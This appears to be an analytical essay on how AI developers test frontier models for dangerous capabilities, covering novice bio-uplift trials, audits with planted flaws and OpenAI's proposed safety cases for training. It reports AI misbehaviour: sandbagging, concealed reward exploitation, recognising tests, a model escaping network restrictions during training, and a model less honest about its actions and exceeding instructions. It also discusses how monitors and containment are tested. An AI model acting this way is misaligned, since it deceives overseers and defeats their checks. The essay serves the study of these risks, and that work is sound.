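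Finally, a model may behave differently because it is being tested, for example by deliberately performing badly, which is called sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. By April 2025 OpenAI was developing tests for it, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In September 2026 the company recommended that developers track how often models recognise a test. A model that can recognise a test could deliberately fail the tasks that matter, and more tests of the same kind would then give almost no further evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability.

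### What "cannot rule out" changes

AI developers must now sometimes show that a model is safe enough without extra protection. Under Anthropic's policy for Claude Opus 4, a model needs stronger safeguards if it reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is "sufficiently far below" one. Finding no dangerous capability is therefore not enough to avoid the safeguards unless the company also shows that the model is below the threshold by a sufficient margin.

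OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards during development as well.

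| Model | What the developer concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Released the model with those safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm | Treated it as High in biology and chemistry |
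| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it had High capability in cybersecurity | Treated it as High |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | OpenAI found that it might have Critical capability in cybersecurity | Tightened security and monitoring, and kept many tasks paused |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | OpenAI classed it as Critical in cybersecurity | Limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group |

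The reasoning resembles that behind Airbus's decision to withdraw the L104 software before anyone knew why an A320 had pitched down. Suppose safeguards cost 1% of the loss they would prevent if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance of danger exceeds 1%. If a developer initially puts that chance at 10%, and tests that would detect the danger 90% of the time find nothing, the estimate falls to 1.1%, which is still too high to justify leaving the safeguards out.

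Precaution can be expensive, though. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

"Cannot rule out" also conveys very little about probability, since a developer could use the phrase whether it thinks the chance of a dangerous capability is 2% or 60%. In December 2025 OpenAI was already assuming that new models could pose a High risk. That policy is cautious, but if a company applies the label to every new model, outsiders can't learn anything from it about a particular one.

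Anthropic's policy does allow the company to rule out a capability threshold. It had earlier determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the stronger safeguards. Anthropic's report on the Opus 4 decision says that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on key tests, which is why the company could no longer rule out the threshold for those safeguards. When it released Opus 4, it still ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards. The two conclusions about Opus 4 are consistent, because a model can be close to one threshold and far below another. To check the second conclusion, an outsider would need to know how far below the higher threshold the model had scored and how hard the engineers had tried to raise the score.

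Developers who add safeguards still rely on searches that find nothing. The protections on Opus 4, which include classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers), are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that consistently get past the protections. When testers look for such a method and fail, the developer has to ask how likely they were to find one if it existed. Clymer and colleagues say that a control argument has the same structure as an inability argument at this step. A control argument does have a practical advantage, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can keep looking for jailbreaks and repair the safeguards after release.

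*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would start with inability arguments and lose them as models crossed thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Less than two years later, OpenAI could no longer use an inability argument for Astra in cybersecurity.

### What a trial with 153 novices could exclude

An exercise on a computer may be a poor measure of what a person could do in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest public trial of its kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have access to either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The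 staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless test virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

This result does not rule out that AI doubled the chance of success. Hong and colleagues estimate that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because only nine people in the trial succeeded. If AI doubled each person's chance of success, we would expect about six of the nine successes to be in the AI group, but there would still be four or fewer in that group about one time in seven by chance.

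The researchers had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of volunteers to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer did. At the 6.6% success rate they saw without AI, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise success to about 12%. A standard calculation suggests that an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 630 volunteers. A developer who thought there was a 50% chance that AI doubled the odds, and who relied only on the statement "no significant difference", should lower that estimate to about 40%, allowing for a 5% rate of false alarms.

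The other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them advanced at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance of some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it is more informative about the size of the effect than the lack of statistical significance alone. It makes a fivefold effect unlikely but is compatible with a twofold one.

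The age of the models limits the result even more. Most of the trial used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available in the sixth week, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Many volunteers also used the models poorly. For example, two in five never uploaded an image, although a picture of the cells might have helped the model advise them. A more practised user in 2026 would have a better model and would probably get more out of it. But in other respects the volunteers had an easier job than a real attacker, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks.

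The models in the trial had scored well on written biology benchmarks but gave novices little measurable help with the whole sequence. If a written test is easier than the real work, failing it is good evidence that a model lacks the capability, but passing it shows only that the danger is possible. Developers whose models pass therefore cannot rule out the danger until a large enough trial provides more evidence.

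### Measuring a search with planted flaws

A developer can estimate the probability that an audit will detect a flaw by planting one that the auditors don't know about, as engineers do with software. Anthropic researchers and their collaborators did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that didn't find it could only talk to the model.

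Three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37%. All the teams also looked for the same flaw, so the result is better evidence about that flaw than about flaws in general. The comparison with the fourth team is limited in the same way, but it suggests that an outside auditor who can only send questions to a model may have a far lower chance of finding anything.

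Automated audits allow many more attempts. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent working alone found the cause of this model's behaviour in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the rate rose to 42%. If attempts succeeded or failed independently, just four would have a 43% chance of including at least one success. Either the investigations tended to miss the same things, or the combining agent often failed to recognise the right answer. In both cases, a developer who treated repeated audits as independent would overestimate the probability of detection.

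For an inability argument, the relevant flaw to plant is a hidden capability. Engineers can train a capable model to perform badly under certain conditions, then see whether testers recover its real performance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers from AISI and other groups found that testers could not reliably tell which models were underperforming on purpose, or sandbagging. Training the models on a correct example consistently restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. This makes training a poor way to detect sandbagging, but the problem matters much less for an inability argument, because a developer who wants to know what a model can do should count any improvement, whatever its cause.

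The main objection is that planted flaws, like planted software bugs, may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw with a short burst of extra training on one theme, which may leave clearer traces than a habit that developed gradually over months. *AuditBench* (2026), which tested detection on 56 models with planted behaviours, supports part of this objection. It found that success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted, so a detection rate measured with one planting method may not hold even for another. Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers often train the model to hide them, while many natural flaws are easy to see once somebody asks the right question.

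If an audit finds 75% of planted flaws and detects natural flaws at the same rate, a clean result lowers the estimated probability of a flaw from 30% to about 10%. If it detects natural flaws half as often, the probability falls only to 21%. Developers could better estimate the detection rate for natural flaws by running their audits on old models whose flaws came to light after release, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o, with auditors who have not heard about those flaws. This estimate would still leave out flaws that nobody has found.

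### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI proposed on 28 September 2026 that developers must produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Eight days earlier, a model in training had got round its network restrictions, and OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

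OpenAI could not use an inability argument for Astra because it had already classed the model as Critical in cybersecurity. The proposal relies instead on other layers, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes as training the model not to cheat, containing it and monitoring what it does. Engineers would attack their own containment using copies of the model from the training run, store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and stop the run if a model too often recognises that it is being tested.

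Requiring a safety case before training continues is an improvement. It makes stopping the default, and it covers the period in which agents have done much of their known damage. Permanent records matter too, because machines made by AECL and Toyota kept no adequate record of what their software had done before an accident. There is also some sign that OpenAI will stop a product because of test results. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that the full proposal would be far better than current practice but was not sure it would be enough.

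The review is the weakest part of OpenAI's proposal. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology site, several senior managers would examine each safety case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them could stop the training run. If three reviewers each had an independent, even chance of noticing a fatal gap, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time. But they work for the same company and would read the same document, presumably written by the team that wants to continue training, so the true figure is probably much closer to 50%. OpenAI does propose to make the managers in charge of the run accountable for the safety case and to include this in their performance reviews. Clymer and colleagues recommended a stronger check, in which outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the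 system is dangerous and the decision-makers read both. British nuclear regulators similarly require independent tests as well as the supplier's own evidence.

Attacking the containment with copies of the model is a good test, but the result goes out of date quickly. The inability of a copy from the tenth day of training to escape is weaker evidence about the model on the thirtieth day, when it may be much more capable. The engineers would have to repeat the attack as training continues and show a safety margin each time. They should also decide in advance which results would stop the run, because people who have already used weeks of computing time will be tempted to find reasons to dismiss a bad result.

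It is unclear how quantitative such a case can be. Anthropic suggested in 2024 that a safety case should ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical threshold because nobody could yet measure AI risk reliably enough to compare with it. They were probably right about the total risk from a system. But developers can still measure how well individual searches work, such as by counting how many planted escape routes their testers find or how many staged violations their monitors catch. Without these figures, reviewers have little reason to be reassured when a search finds nothing.

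The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares AI safety cases with those in older industries, stresses that a safety case should follow a system from early development until it goes out of service. OpenAI has since moved closer to this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it is released to the public.

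By the start of December, OpenAI was also proposing that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross agreed capability thresholds, but it did not say who would enforce this. It wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Outsiders cannot verify the company's perplexity figures, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Unless the other tests detect those improvements, a model could become considerably more dangerous without triggering a review.
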